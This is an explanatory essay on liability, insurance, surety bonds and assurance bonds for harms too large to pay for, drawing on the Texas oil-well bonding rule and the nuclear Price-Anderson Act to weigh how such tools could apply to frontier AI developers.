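# Liability, insurance, bonds, deposits and bets when an AI catastrophe is too large to pay for

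## Why the threat of paying later weakens as the harm grows

Liability law makes people and companies pay for the damage they do to others. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives anyone running a dangerous activity a reason to take care. A trucking company that must pay for its crashes has an incentive to service its brakes, even if no official knows anything about brakes.

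Legal scholars and economists have asked whether the threat of having to pay for harm could work on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their proposals include lawsuits, compulsory insurance, bonds whose investors lose money when a disaster strikes, deposits that a developer forfeits, and betting markets on catastrophe. All of these depend on somebody paying, and a large enough disaster can bankrupt the payer, close the courts or leave nobody alive. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates the scale with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Somebody might use an AI system to release a worse virus, and no AI company could pay for that damage alone.

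### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone who cannot pay the full award, including rich companies if the harm is big enough. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

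The mathematics is short, and simplest in the form that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gave it. Let x be the amount spent on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. The best level of precaution for society as a whole is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·h

which is the cost of care plus the expected damage. Now take a firm with assets A under strict liability, meaning that it owes damages for any harm it causes, whether or not anyone proves negligence. It minimises

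x + p(x)·min(h, A)

because it cannot lose more than it has. Society gains from further precaution until the last dollar spent removes just one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops when the last dollar removes one dollar of its own expected loss, and if A is smaller than h it reaches that point too early. The poorer the firm, the earlier it stops.

Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year, for a net gain to society of $3 billion. But a firm that can lose at most $100 billion would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.5 billion a year, so it would not spend the $2 billion. It would need $400 billion at stake to break even.

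With the firm and the precaution held fixed, the gap widens as the harm grows:

| Harm from an accident | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to the firm | Share of the harm the firm can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | 25% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| $16 trillion | $80 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.6% |

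The firm's saving stays the same as the harm grows. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that damages above what a company would fetch in liquidation "deter nothing".

Shavell's result covers both carelessness and whether the firm should be in the business at all. Without the precaution, the firm in the example imposes $10 billion of expected harm a year but expects to lose only $1 billion. Any project that earns it more than $1 billion therefore looks worthwhile to the firm, but if the project's benefits are less than $10 billion, everyone else would have been better off without it.

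A negligence rule strengthens the incentive somewhat, because a firm that takes the care a court would require owes nothing. If courts treated the $2 billion precaution as required, taking it would eliminate the firm's 1% chance of losing everything to liability. The firm would then take the precaution if it had $200 billion to lose, rather than $400 billion. This works only if a court can tell afterwards which precautions were worth taking, and a firm with $100 billion would still decline. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly on other grounds, but still concludes that liability after the event is inadequate alone. One reason, which applies even to firms that could pay, is that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems.

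### What a firm really has at stake

Limited liability and corporate structure make A smaller than the wealth of the people who profit from the risk. Shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds them responsible for the company's debts. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states, including Delaware, typically set no minimum capital for a new corporation, so founders did not have to put in much. A company can also arrange its corporate structure to keep assets out of a court's reach.

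*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on work showing that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets, which increases what they have at stake. For a fast-growing AI company, future profits may be most of the value. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that much of what young AI companies own is know-how and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell. The owners may therefore have far more to lose than victims could collect, so a firm can have a strong motive to avoid disaster even if it is too poor to compensate anybody properly. That motive still has a limit, and the expectation of a government bailout lowers it. Trout also cites studies that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in environmental harms, including those from oil drilling.

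A further complication comes from Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*. Shavell's model treats care as effort, like paying attention at the wheel, which leaves the driver's bank balance alone. Corporate safety mostly costs money. A dollar that a firm spends on safety is a dollar its victims cannot collect if it later goes bankrupt, so part of the spending comes out of money the firm would have lost anyway. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the firm's problem as minimising

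x + p(x)·(A − x)

and a dollar of care then costs the firm only 1 − p dollars. If disaster is as likely as not, safety is half price, and a firm might buy more of it than is efficient. Beard's conclusion was that a potentially bankrupt firm may take too little care or too much.

The discount nearly vanishes for rare disasters. At a probability of 1% or less, a dollar of safety costs the firm at least 99 cents, and in the worked example the stake at which it buys the precaution falls from $400 billion to $398 billion. A developer who put the chance at 10% would save only ten cents on the dollar, which is small compared with the 90% of a trillion-dollar harm that it would never pay for. Trout adds that the discount applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that makes one less severe.

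### Three ways the money can fail to arrive

Economists have studied insolvency more than the other failures. A harm is bankrupting if it exceeds the responsible firm's assets and insurance while courts and markets still work. In the 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, from AXRP, Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people. American regulators use roughly $10 million per life, which would put the damage at $10 trillion, though courts tend to value lives somewhat lower. The victims would have a valid claim and a working court, but they would have to share whatever the bankrupt company left behind.

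Putting more money behind a firm's promise to pay for harm can restore the threat, up to a point. An insurer can guarantee the promise, or the firm's rivals can, as Friedman proposes. The firm can also post collateral, which is money set aside in advance so that payment does not depend on the firm's solvency.

A system-breaking harm is one so large that courts, insurers or the state can no longer collect or pay. The firm might still be solvent on paper, but there are no functioning courts to hear the case, banks to transfer the money or police to enforce the order. Extra assets do little good if nobody can seize them, and collateral helps only if its holder can still release it to the right people.

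Then there is extinction, after which nobody can sue and nobody can spend an award. No amount of collateral changes that.

Smaller harms can go unpaid simply because nobody traces them to the culprit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from insolvency because scholars had long used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. More assets would help an insolvent defendant pay, but victims still couldn't collect from a defendant they never find.

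### What a promise to pay is worth today

In all of these cases, today's value of a dollar promised for after an event is the probability of the event, times the chance that somebody collects the dollar, times what a dollar will be worth by then.

In the worked example, the law sets damages at $1 trillion for an event with a 1% chance of happening each year, which makes the expected damages $10 billion a year. Victims can collect only a tenth of the award, so the firm expects to pay $1 billion a year. Suppose the accident would also leave only a one-in-five chance that the courts still function. The expected payment then falls to $0.2 billion a year, and the $2 billion precaution saves the firm only $0.1 billion a year.

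Money can be worth more or less after a disaster than before it. After an ordinary disaster, a dollar may be worth more than usual to a family that has lost its home, which is why people buy insurance. A dollar is worth much less if the shops are empty and the currency has collapsed. After extinction it is worth nothing, so raising the damages cannot strengthen the threat.

A developer still has a reason to avoid extinction, since its staff would die too. Weil accepts this in the AXRP interview but replies that people give less weight to their own deaths than they should give to the loss of eight billion lives and all of future civilisation. The staff's motive comes from self-preservation, and a court cannot strengthen or adjust it.

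This problem matters most if the expected harm from AI comes mainly from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* holds that it does. If most of the expected harm came from accidents costing a few billion dollars, large developers could pay, and ordinary liability would mostly be enough. Someone who thinks uncompensable catastrophes are extremely unlikely therefore has much less reason to want other measures.

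The obvious way around the rule is to collect the money earlier. Suppose someone charged the firm for its full expected harm every year, which is $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The firm would save $5 billion by spending $2 billion, so it would buy the precaution, even though the same $100 billion in assets gave it no reason to before. Insurance premiums can work like this. In an example from Shavell's later paper, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and so expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so few people would buy it voluntarily. A firm with $100 billion that insured itself against a $1 trillion claim would spend nine-tenths of its premium on losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

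Payment before the event also has weaknesses. It encourages care only if the charge falls when the firm takes more care, so somebody has to be able to see that care. In Shavell's model, if insurers cannot see it, a firm with full compulsory cover takes no care, because neither its premium nor its losses depend on what it does. This is moral hazard, the drop in care that follows when somebody else bears the loss. An insurer also pays victims only after the event. Weil points out that the insurer is also judgment-proof for the most extreme risks, so those risks barely affect the premium.

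### Compensating victims and deterring developers

Liability is meant both to compensate victims and to make firms more careful. In an ordinary lawsuit the same payment does both, but when the defendant cannot pay, a measure can serve one purpose without the other. Shavell suggests that victims could buy their own insurance against defendants who cannot pay, or that the state could set up a public fund. Either might compensate every victim in full without giving the firm any more reason to be careful. A fee that a developer pays into the treasury can make the developer more careful without compensating any victim.

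Shavell doubts that compensation is the best argument for making firms hold assets or insurance. A survey of the American tort system found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out, with lawyers taking much of the rest, so the stronger argument may be that these requirements make firms more careful. For AI, the difference between compensation and deterrence matters most in the case of extinction, because nobody can compensate the victims. It is still possible to deter the people who might cause it, but only if they have to hand over the money beforehand.

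Four questions apply to any such arrangement: what event triggers payment, when the payer gives up the money, who sets the amount, and what must survive for the mechanism to work. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judgment triggers payment, and the firm gives up the money only after the harm has happened and the courts have finished with the case. A judge or jury sets the amount by looking back at the damage. For this to work, the firm must still have enough assets to pay the award, a court must be able to enforce it, the currency must still have value, and someone must be left to receive it.

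## Texas oil wells: requiring security before drilling

In 2002 Texas began requiring every oil and gas operator to put up financial security as a condition of its licence. The rule applied to thousands of companies, most of them tiny. The economist Judson Boomhower measured its effects, mainly in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). His results are some of the clearest evidence that firms behave worse when they cannot pay for the damage they do, and that requiring security in advance improves their behaviour.

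### What operators owed, and how they got out of it

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak brine and oil into groundwater and methane into the air if it isn't plugged. Texas requires the operator to plug the well, and bankruptcy does not cancel that duty. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion Dollar Cleanup Bill to the Public* describes a case in which an owner sold its valuable wells and tried to abandon the others. The court held that the bankrupt estate still had to plug them.

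Texas law gives the state a claim on an insolvent producer's assets ahead of secured lenders, but that claim is worth little if the company owns nothing. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," a bankruptcy lawyer says of oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026). The well then becomes an orphan, and the state plugs it at public expense, often years later.

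In the study's *Online Appendix*, Boomhower put the expected damage from one orphan well at about $119,900 in 2012 dollars, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater. He assumed a roughly 3% chance that the well would contaminate a water source, at a cost of $4.3 million. He warns that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Before the rule, 40% of Texas operators had revenue below about $86,000 a year and 80% had revenue below about $1.05 million, so one polluted water source would have cost most of them several years of revenue.

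### How a surety bond works

Texas imposed a partial bond requirement in 1991. The legislature extended it to all operators in June 2001, and the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, began applying the new rule in March 2002. An operator can file a bond, a bank's letter of credit or cash. The statute that West's *H.B. No. 2482* proposed to amend sets the bond for an individual well at $2 per foot of depth, so a 5,000-foot well needs a $10,000 bond. Operators can instead file one "blanket" bond for all their wells, and McFarland, a Texas oil and gas lawyer, writes that most do.

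A surety bond is a guarantee from a third party, the surety. In Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5PB* form, the operator and the surety jointly promise to pay the state a fixed sum, and the promise lapses if the operator follows the rules. The insurance broker AssuredPartners stresses in *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* that this is not insurance. If the state makes a claim, the surety pays and then tries to recover the money from the operator. Sureties typically charge 2.5% to 3.5% of the bond each year and ask for collateral worth 50% to 100% of it. For a $10,000 bond, the operator would pay $250 to $350 a year and put up $5,000 to $10,000 as collateral.

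The surety therefore loses money mainly when the operator cannot repay it, which is also when the operator would have left its wells to the state. This gives the surety a reason to find out which operators are likely to fail. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums in Texas depend on an operator's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record. An operator with little money and a bad record pays more or cannot find a surety willing to issue a bond. Because the operator still owes the surety for any claim, a bond weakens its incentive to be careful much less than insurance would.

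### What happened after 2002

Operators in Texas renew their licences once a year, in a month that the Commission assigns. The new rule applied to each operator from its first renewal after the start date, so in September 2002 some already had bonds and others did not, although all faced the same oil price. Boomhower found no sign that operators with early months differed in size from those with late ones, so he could compare the two groups' output within the same month. For other outcomes, he compared the periods before and after the rule, and used producers in Louisiana to check that a national shock had not caused the change.

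Many small operators quit rather than post security. The table gives his estimates of the share of established operators leaving the industry in each year, counted from March to February:

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
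| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The comparison with Louisiana gives a similar answer: the rule raised the exit rate in its first year by about 7.5 percentage points.

Operators that left after posting bonds abandoned far fewer wells. Departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about three afterwards. Weighted by the number of leases each firm ran, the rate fell by 65%. The firms that quit in 2002 to avoid the bond never posted one, so this improvement began only in March 2003. The count comes from a state list that omits some wells the state has since plugged. This would distort the result only if Texas had favoured plugging wells from one period over the other, and Boomhower saw no reason to think it had.

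Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms, but barely changed among large firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower could not reliably match many of the records to operators and had to use statewide totals.

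The rule reduced output only slightly, with production by the smallest 80% of firms falling by about 5%. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. Small firms' better leases changed operator at more than three times the usual rate. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was mainly high-cost and may have done more harm than good.

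So part of the improvement came from operators taking more care, and part from the worst operators leaving. A regulator can accept either, but a bond that works by driving out weak firms needs stronger and safer firms ready to take over their work.

### Moving danger into companies with little to lose

If requiring security in advance makes companies behave better, a company that can arrange to have less at stake should behave worse. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where workers fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A large company that expects such claims can hand the dangerous task to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time anybody sues. Ringleb and Wiggins studied how many small corporations entered hazardous industries around a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. They estimated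 that the wish to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. That is a large effect to attribute to one motive when much else changed over those 13 years, and the pattern of entry cannot show why any particular firm was set up.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provides a sharper test. It strengthened parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The ruling changed the position of some subsidiaries and not others, so Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, could compare how pollution changed in the two groups. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents gained protection. These plants were spending less on pollution control, and their production had not grown enough to explain the rise. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a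 commentary on the paper, reports that their production-related abatement fell by 15% to 17%.

Exposing lenders to clean-up costs also seems to reduce pollution, even when no bond is required, because it gives them the same reason as a surety to monitor the firm. A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil exposed creditors in this way by making certain clean-up duties harder to shed in bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that lenders then charged the affected firms more, and that pollution fell among firms close to bankruptcy that released the chemicals subject to those duties.

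Companies can also distance themselves from a liability by using subsidiaries or selling assets. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This correlation may not be causal, since firms with dirty plants may choose more layers for other reasons. Oil operators can sell their ageing wells, and the economist Sarah Armitage explains in Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* how such sales can lead to wells being abandoned.

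### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

A state that wants firms to have more at stake can require them to own a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. In the 2005 paper whose model appears in the previous section, Shavell worked out when each is better.

A minimum-assets rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. It does not change how much care the people it lets in take, and it shuts out some poor people whose activity would have been worth its risks. For that reason, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm. Compulsory insurance is easier to satisfy because a person needs only enough money for the premium. If insurers can see how much care each customer takes, the best insurance rule is better than the best assets rule. If they cannot, either may be better, and Shavell gives an example of each.

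In the first example, an accident does $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are, so the expected harm is $10. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 from the activity and one-third would gain $15, so only the second group should take part. Requiring participants to own at least $50 discourages the $5 group, because anyone who qualifies expects to lose at least $5, but it also bars everyone in the $15 group who owns less than $50. If full insurance is required instead, the $10 premium keeps the $5 group out, and anyone in the $15 group who can afford it can take part.

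In the second example, a precaution costing $2.49 cuts the chance of the same accident from 15% to 10%. Half the people own $20 and half own $50. Requiring at least $50 in assets excludes the poorer half, and the richer half takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by $2.50 (5% of $50). If the minimum is replaced with an insurance requirement strict enough to exclude the poorer half, the richer half must buy cover too, and the premium leaves them with less than $46.34 to lose. The precaution then saves them less than $2.32, which is below its $2.49 cost, so they stop taking it.

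These results assume that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed the model so that care makes accidents smaller, and found that completely banning people who cannot pay from the activity could then be best. Shavell notes that firms, unlike individuals, can often borrow against their expected profits. A premium is therefore less likely to stop a worthwhile business, which strengthens the case for full compulsory insurance as long as the insurer can see what the firm is doing.

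The Texas rule combines a small minimum-assets requirement, in the form of a cash deposit, with some features of insurance. A surety, like an insurer, has reason to examine the operator, but the operator still bears the loss if it can afford to.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the bill

The Texas bonds are a poor source of cleanup money. The state holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the $37.9 billion that plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. This comparison exaggerates the public's exposure, since solvent operators will plug many of those wells themselves. Figures for firms that did go bankrupt are a better guide. *Fueling Failure*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020 and found $281 million in bonds against $1.6 billion in environmental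 liabilities by the companies' own estimates.

Required bonds also fall short outside Texas. Ho compared 13 states in *Managing Environmental Liability* and found that in 11 of them the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026) cites an estimate that, by the end of 2021, federal and tribal land held no fewer than 15,913 documented orphan wells.

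Although the bond covered only about a twelfth of the expected damage from a single 5,000-foot well, it had a large effect, probably because it was large for the operators that reacted. Finding $10,000 in collateral, or persuading a surety to sign, is a serious obstacle for a business that takes in $50,000 a year. The largest operators could meet the requirement easily, and their behaviour barely changed.

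Some states have started to require larger bonds. Utah now ties the amount to a company's production and its number of wells at risk of abandonment, and Environmental Defense Fund (2026) called Texas the next major test. The main objection is that nobody will supply the larger bonds. Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, argued that supporters of a New Mexico proposal had ignored whether private surety and insurance markets could meet its requirements.

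### A bond as large as the worst case

The ecological economists Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed a much stricter requirement in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. A firm would have to deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage its activity might do. A third party would hold the money in an interest-bearing escrow account. The firm would get it back only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If the damage did happen, the money would pay for repairs and compensation.

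Assurance bonds are meant for risks whose probability nobody knows. A regulator normally has to show that an activity is dangerous before restricting it, so the firm benefits from uncertainty. Under an assurance bond, uncertainty costs the firm money, which gives it a reason to pay for research that might settle the matter. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, add that the firm could recover the bond in portions as the evidence improved, with a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes. They answer the objection that only large businesses could afford the bond by arguing that a business unable to carry the risk should not pass it to the public. Kysar later recommended such bonds for nanotechnology, whose risks and benefits were both highly uncertain.

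Shavell argues that the best minimum asset requirement is less than the full harm, while Costanza and his colleagues want firms to deposit enough to cover the worst case. They disagree about how much it costs a firm to tie up money. Shavell accepts that if firms could raise assets at no cost, the ideal requirement would equal the harm. Costanza and Cornwell think the cost is close to zero, because the deposit earns interest and the firm loses only the difference between that interest and what it could have earned elsewhere.

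They may be right about a modest bond, but not about a very large one. The $1 trillion accident from the previous section has an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If the escrow account earned three percentage points less than the firm's other investments, a full bond would cost $30 billion a year, three times the expected harm. A firm with $100 billion could not post the bond itself, and a surety would have to be able to lose $1 trillion.

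### From wells to frontier AI

Trout cites Boomhower's study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, and argues for a mandate covering catastrophic AI risks. But Trout classifies catastrophic accidents as rare and costing more than $100 million, while a leaking well belongs with the small, frequent accidents. Sureties in Texas could draw on the records of thousands of operators, and one abandoned well could not ruin them. Sureties for AI would have only a handful of frontier developers to assess and no past catastrophes to base prices on, and the losses from a single event could exceed everything a surety owned.

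The Texas rule affected businesses for which a few thousand dollars was a lot of money. A bond that a frontier developer could easily afford would probably have as little effect as the Texas bonds had on the largest oil companies. A bond large enough to affect frontier developers might push out smaller ones. Pushing out smaller firms helped in Texas because the larger firms had better records, but nobody has shown the same for AI.

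Refunding a bond would also be harder for AI. An inspector can check whether an operator has plugged a well, but a developer asking for its assurance bond back would have to show that a system will not cause a disaster. A record without disasters would be weak evidence, because a system with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

The evidence on corporate structure applies more directly to AI, because a developer could train or run its riskiest systems in a subsidiary with few assets, much as the parents of chemical companies gained from keeping liabilities in their subsidiaries. A bond requirement for AI would have to bind the parent company or be large enough to be effective even if it bound only the subsidiary.

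The condition for collecting on a Texas bond may be the most useful part to copy. The state can claim the money when an operator fails to plug a well, even if no water has been contaminated. A regulator could make an AI developer forfeit money for skipping a required test or leaving a model poorly secured, while the developer is still solvent and the courts are still open. To deter violations, the sum multiplied by the chance of being caught would have to exceed what the developer saves by breaking the rule, but the sum would not have to match the harm from a catastrophe. The rule must also reduce the danger, and plugging a well prevents contamination far more reliably than any current test makes a frontier model safe.

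## Nuclear power: shared insurance, capped liability and the state behind both

In the 1950s American insurers faced many of the problems that sureties for AI would face now. There were few reactors to insure and no past accidents to base prices on, and one meltdown could have cost more than any insurer owned, so electricity companies were wary of building reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which arranged a source of compensation for victims and capped what the industry would have to pay them.

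Congress last extended the Act in 2024, to the end of 2065, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors.

### How reactor owners replaced the government

The original cap was $560 million per accident. Private insurers provided $60 million and the federal government promised the other $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the Commission's report to Congress, describes how the industry gradually took over the government's share. In 1975 Congress made the owners of large reactors promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor if a serious accident happened at any reactor in the country. These promises are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. When the 80th large reactor received its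 licence in 1982, the promises came to $400 million and private insurance to $160 million. Together they covered the $560 million, so the federal promise effectively ended for large reactors. Congress later raised the amount per reactor, and the cap rose with it.

Private insurance grew much less. Insurers first offered $60 million of cover, four times as much as they had ever offered another American industry. In 2019, after six decades of experience with reactors, they covered a single site for up to $450 million, which was less than the original limit after inflation ($546 million in 2019 dollars). Nearly all the extra money came from reactor owners promising to pay for one another's accidents.

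### Who would pay for a $30 billion accident

Victims of a nuclear accident can claim against the reactor's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences. Victims then need to prove only that they suffered a loss and that the radiation caused it, which amounts to strict liability.

Suppose an accident at one large reactor does $30 billion of damage to the public. At current amounts, the bill would be divided like this:

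| Part of the damage | Who pays | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.5 billion | The site's private insurers | After the accident, in return for premiums collected beforehand |
| Next $15.0 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | After the accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year |
| Next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | After the accident |
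| Last $13.7 billion | Whoever Congress decides, or nobody | After Congress acts |

Published totals for the scheme differ because the amount per reactor rises with inflation every five years, the number of reactors changes, and some totals include the surcharge. Arceneaux and colleagues gave $13.4 billion in 2020, the American Nuclear Society gives about $16.1 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives $16.3 billion, the figure used here.

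The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill but delays payment to victims. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay at most $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If an owner defaulted, the insurers would advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than a fifth of what an owner owes for one reactor, and then try to recover the money.

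In 1975 Congress promised to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public if damage exceeded the cap. In 1988 it added the goal of full and prompt compensation. The law does not specify where the money would come from.

Plant owners have modelled the most extreme accidents at their own reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the damage outside the plant, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

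### What the insurer inspects and what it charges for

All the plants buy their site insurance from one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which had 23 member companies in 2019. Its engineers visit plants to gather information for setting premiums and to recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, these visits supplement inspections by the Commission and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

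The pool has had too few losses to calculate prices from them, so its underwriters rely on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, size and containment building, and the people and property nearby. They also compare its radioactive releases, abnormal events and compliance with regulations with those of other insured reactors, and give a credit for a good record or add a surcharge for a bad one. Size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator can do little about either once it has built the plant.

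In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $315 million a year. If a better safety record reduced the premium by a fifth, the operator would save $220,000, or 0.07% of its revenue. The pool also refunds up to 75% of premiums when claims are low, but it bases the refund on the whole industry's claims, so careless operators benefit from the good records of careful ones.

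The discounts alone therefore seem too small to change how operators run their reactors. The pool probably has more influence through its power to refuse cover, because operators need financial protection to keep their licences, have always used insurance to provide it, and can buy that insurance from only one pool. It is hard to say how much the inspections achieve, because the public account of the pool's methods comes largely from the pool itself and two other organisations inspect the same plants.

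The insurers also have little financial reason to care how bad the worst accident could be. Their policy pays at most $500 million over the life of a site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so an accident that does $600 million of damage costs them the same as one that does $30 billion.

### How much of the bill reaches the operator

In the $30 billion example, a company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay $165.9 million towards the public's losses, or about half of 1%. Insurers pay the first $500 million. Between there and the cap, the company pays about one cent of each additional dollar, because 95 reactors share the cost equally. Above the cap, it pays nothing more unless Congress decides otherwise. A company with 20 reactors would pay about 21 cents of each dollar in the shared layer, so retrospective premiums give large owners a stronger reason to be careful.

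Retrospective premiums also give every owner a reason to worry about the others, since an owner pays as much in these premiums for an accident at a rival's plant as for one at its own. That could encourage owners to inspect one another, and the industry does have its own inspectors. But owners would want inspectors even without the premiums, because a meltdown anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant.

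The fee for the old federal promise did even less to encourage care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the government set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Two plants of the same size paid the same fee, even if one had well-trained staff and the other's staff ignored alarms. The fee could influence how large a reactor a company built, but after the design stage, more care would not lower it.

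Another part of the Act lets the government pay for all the damage and still penalise carelessness. The Department of Energy hires contractors to run its nuclear facilities and covers their entire liability for accidents, so damages give them no reason to be careful. The law therefore allows the department to fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees who break them knowingly and wilfully can face criminal charges. The department can impose these fines before anyone is hurt, while the contractor can still pay. Fines on nonprofit contractors cannot exceed the management fees they earn under the contract.

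### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The largest test of the scheme came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and asked them to return any unspent money, and some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses.

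By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses such as legal costs. No American accident has cost more than the private insurance covers, so none has triggered retrospective premiums. The scheme has paid modest claims quickly, but there has been no test of whether the owners of 95 reactors would all pay after a disaster.

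Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public, and the owner also lost the reactor. Losses like these give an operator a much stronger reason to prevent a meltdown than its liability to the public does. But they do not depend on how many people live nearby, so they do little to encourage measures that would protect the public once a meltdown had begun.

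After the accident the Commission began requiring insurance for damage to the plant itself, now at least $1.06 billion per site. This insurance again weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents, unless the insurer monitors the plant closely. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, sells this cover and employs its own loss-prevention engineers. After a large loss it can demand ten times a member's annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. It has never done so, but in case it does, it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral.

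### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy because it lets the industry avoid the full cost of its worst accidents. Beyond Nuclear's *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* describes the Act as a shield against full liability and criticizes Congress for preparing to renew it with little public scrutiny. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a reliable source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not, and has cost taxpayers very little. Arceneaux and colleagues make the same point about cost, but the low cost so far is weak evidence against a subsidy, because a free guarantee against a rare disaster costs taxpayers nothing until the disaster happens.

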